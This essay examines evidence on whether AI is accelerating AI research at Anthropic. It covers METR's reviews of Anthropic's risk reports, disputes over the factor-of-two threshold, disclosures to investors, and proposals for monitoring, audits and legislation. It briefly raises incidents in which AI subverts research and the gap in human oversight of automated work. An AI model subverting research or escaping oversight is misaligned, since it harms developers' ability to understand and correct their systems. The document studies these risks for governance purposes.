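Testers can check a model's ability by giving it tasks and seeing whether it fails, which seems easier than checking pace. Once the model stops failing, the tests no longer show how capable it is. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without more hard tasks. The model still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures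 of success. Based on all the evidence, METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

METR's September assessment of the next model, Mythos 5.1, relied less on METR's own tests and mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). Anthropic's August risk report kept the risk from automated research at "low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, says the company was less confident in this judgement than before because its best task-based tests had saturated.

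When tests can no longer show whether a model falls short of a threshold, a company can ask its staff whether the model could do their work. In its February risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey as part of its argument that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions, and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", which can matter in a small survey because one answer among 20 people is 5% of the result.

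METR's more important objection was to the argument itself. Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before then, a possibility that a pace test covers.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons that Anthropic's report didn't give. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own tests had shown that the model couldn't do research in important areas, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any such area. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It was fair to judge a model already in use this way, but evidence gathered after a release can't inform the decision to release the model.

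METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response, so it wrote a second review that took the planned changes into account. In that version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still thought the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR published both versions, so readers could see what Anthropic had changed after outside criticism.

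### From "less than 2" to "met"

By August the dispute had shifted from what AI could do to how much it sped up research. Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. The private version, as Brinsa quotes it, was less definite: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

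In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Zinner adds, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

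The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small for anyone to measure. A bigger question is how sure a company has to be before it acts, which it can decide without changing the wording of the threshold. METR's estimate from Anthropic's capability index was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If later estimates have proportionally wide intervals, a company that requires the whole interval to be above 2 would count the threshold as crossed at a central estimate of about 2.5, while one that requires only that the interval include 2 would do so at about 1.4.

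Anthropic's position then changed quickly in the filings for its planned public share offering. The original prospectus, filed on 26 October, warned investors that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November the company added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, though it had not yet designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its general pace and the models it expected to build rather than the performance of its current ones.

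One day earlier, Anthropic had published its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and risks. In it, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain, and that the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. The system card's conclusions and the later determination can both be true, because the first are about one model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

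Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, the company plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, an approach it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, more systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and risk reports with outside review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

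Anthropic also told investors that it has no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models by itself without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that becomes technically possible (杨, 2026, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*). On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause protects the public from misuse of new models, but it doesn't by itself prevent the company's own staff from using them to speed up research.

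### Noticing too late

METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, almost four months after the date in question. A lab working at twice its old pace would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in almost eight months.

Most of the evidence about pace arrives late. A capability index scores finished models, so it reflects research done months earlier, before a training run that may have lasted three months. The lab then needs several models to tell a new trend from a lucky result. Anthropic's index rose by about 15 points a year before late 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. Three months after the change, the two trends were only 3.5 points apart. If a single model's score could be wrong by 3 points, the lab would probably need at least half a year of new models to be confident that the pace had changed.

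Anthropic reduces this delay by counting a doubling that it expects. This makes sense for a safety measure, especially when the first steps are mostly better records and more checks, because a false alarm then does much less harm than a missed doubling. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic redacted its forecasts from METR's public assessment, and Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. If Anthropic had forecast a factor of 1.8 instead of 2 and decided to wait, nobody outside the company could have objected.

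More precise thresholds might not solve the problem. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Researchers in the survey doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the runaway progress people worry about. For example, a lab can measure exactly how long a model takes to finish a standard coding task, but a change in that time may hardly affect the pace of research.

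### The company as its own judge

Anthropic defines the threshold, collects the data, decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and controls how much of the evidence the public sees. A company in that position could get the answer it wants without saying anything false, for example by choosing a convenient baseline, requiring a high degree of certainty, or describing 1.97 as "less than 2".

A company can also rewrite its threshold. Anthropic put three versions of its policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since February. The newest version took effect one week before 15 July, the date of the models that METR thought might have crossed the threshold. This isn't evidence of bad faith. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the new definitions as more specific than the old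 ones, which can make it easier to hold a company to its word. But if a company changes a threshold while approaching it, outsiders need to see how the latest models would have scored under both versions.

How much outside review helps depends on its terms. For the Mythos 5.1 assessment in September, METR wrote the first draft of the summary, and Anthropic could then review and edit it. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different part of the August risk report. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage, though it did neither. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact only information that wasn't public, and METR had the right to tell readers when a redaction affected its findings. The November terms were clearly better, and in the same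 months METR's access grew from a company report to internal data and interviews. But all of this still depended on Anthropic's consent, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details could help other labs. That concern doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a government that can keep it secret.

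Investors learned of the 10 November determination before most other people. Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States have to disclose important risks, and investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. These rules probably gave Anthropic a stronger reason to be accurate than its voluntary policy did. But they protect investors, and they don't apply to a lab that isn't selling shares to the public.

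### What companies would have to report, and to whom

Chan and colleagues propose dividing the monitoring among companies, governments and outside researchers. Companies would track how far AI has automated their research, whether it speeds up safety work as much as other work, and how it affects oversight. Governments would set up confidential reporting on the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts research, how labs divide their compute, and the share of research spending that goes to compute. Outside researchers would estimate what they can from public sources, such as the number of researchers a lab employs.

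These reports are meant to show what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap. If agents produce five times as much code, there is more to review, and researchers who no longer write code themselves may get worse at spotting mistakes. Automation can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and save people time that they could spend on checking. A regulator who knew only that AI led 40% of a lab's research could not tell whether the gap was widening or narrowing.

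Bodkin and colleagues object that such figures don't show when to stop, and propose a threshold based on human understanding. Independent auditors would pick an important piece of research, such as a change to a training method, and ask the team responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. The team would have to understand the code's design and behaviour thoroughly, but not explain things about the model that nobody in the field understands. If the team failed, work on that piece would stop until they could explain it. A team that failed repeatedly would lose permission to release anything.

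A lab can cross this threshold only by losing track of its own work, however fast or slow the research is. An audit would also catch an employee who approves everything without reading it, which a rule requiring human approval would not. But auditors can examine only a sample, and a team that relied on an agent's judgement when it made a decision might still pass the audit by studying hard beforehand. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried the audits inside a frontier lab, so it is unclear how much the audits would slow research.

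Other proposals would limit how much AI can speed up AI research. Bodkin and colleagues mention a plan by Lifland and others to cap the compute that labs may use for research into more capable AI, and to make them wait before using a new model for AI research. A waiting period would give outsiders time to test a model before it helps build the next one. Rules that start at a model's public release come too late for this, because labs use their newest models internally first.

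In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes principles for AI legislation. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. So far, that decision has mostly been left to developers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This gives a voluntary policy like Anthropic's some legal force. Developers must publish any substantially changed version, with their reasons for the change, within 30 days. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so the Act covers models that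 a lab never releases. But companies write their own frameworks, and as passed, the Act doesn't require them to report how fast their research is going or how much of it AI does.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify well how much those people have to understand. This duty also concerns oversight of finished systems, whereas the worry about automated research is that the people building the next system may not understand how it came about.

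The US Congress could get the missing evidence without a new law. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and says it should want to see METR's full report. A subpoena could establish what METR saw in October 2026, but Congress would have to issue another for each later assessment and each company unless it also made regular reporting compulsory.
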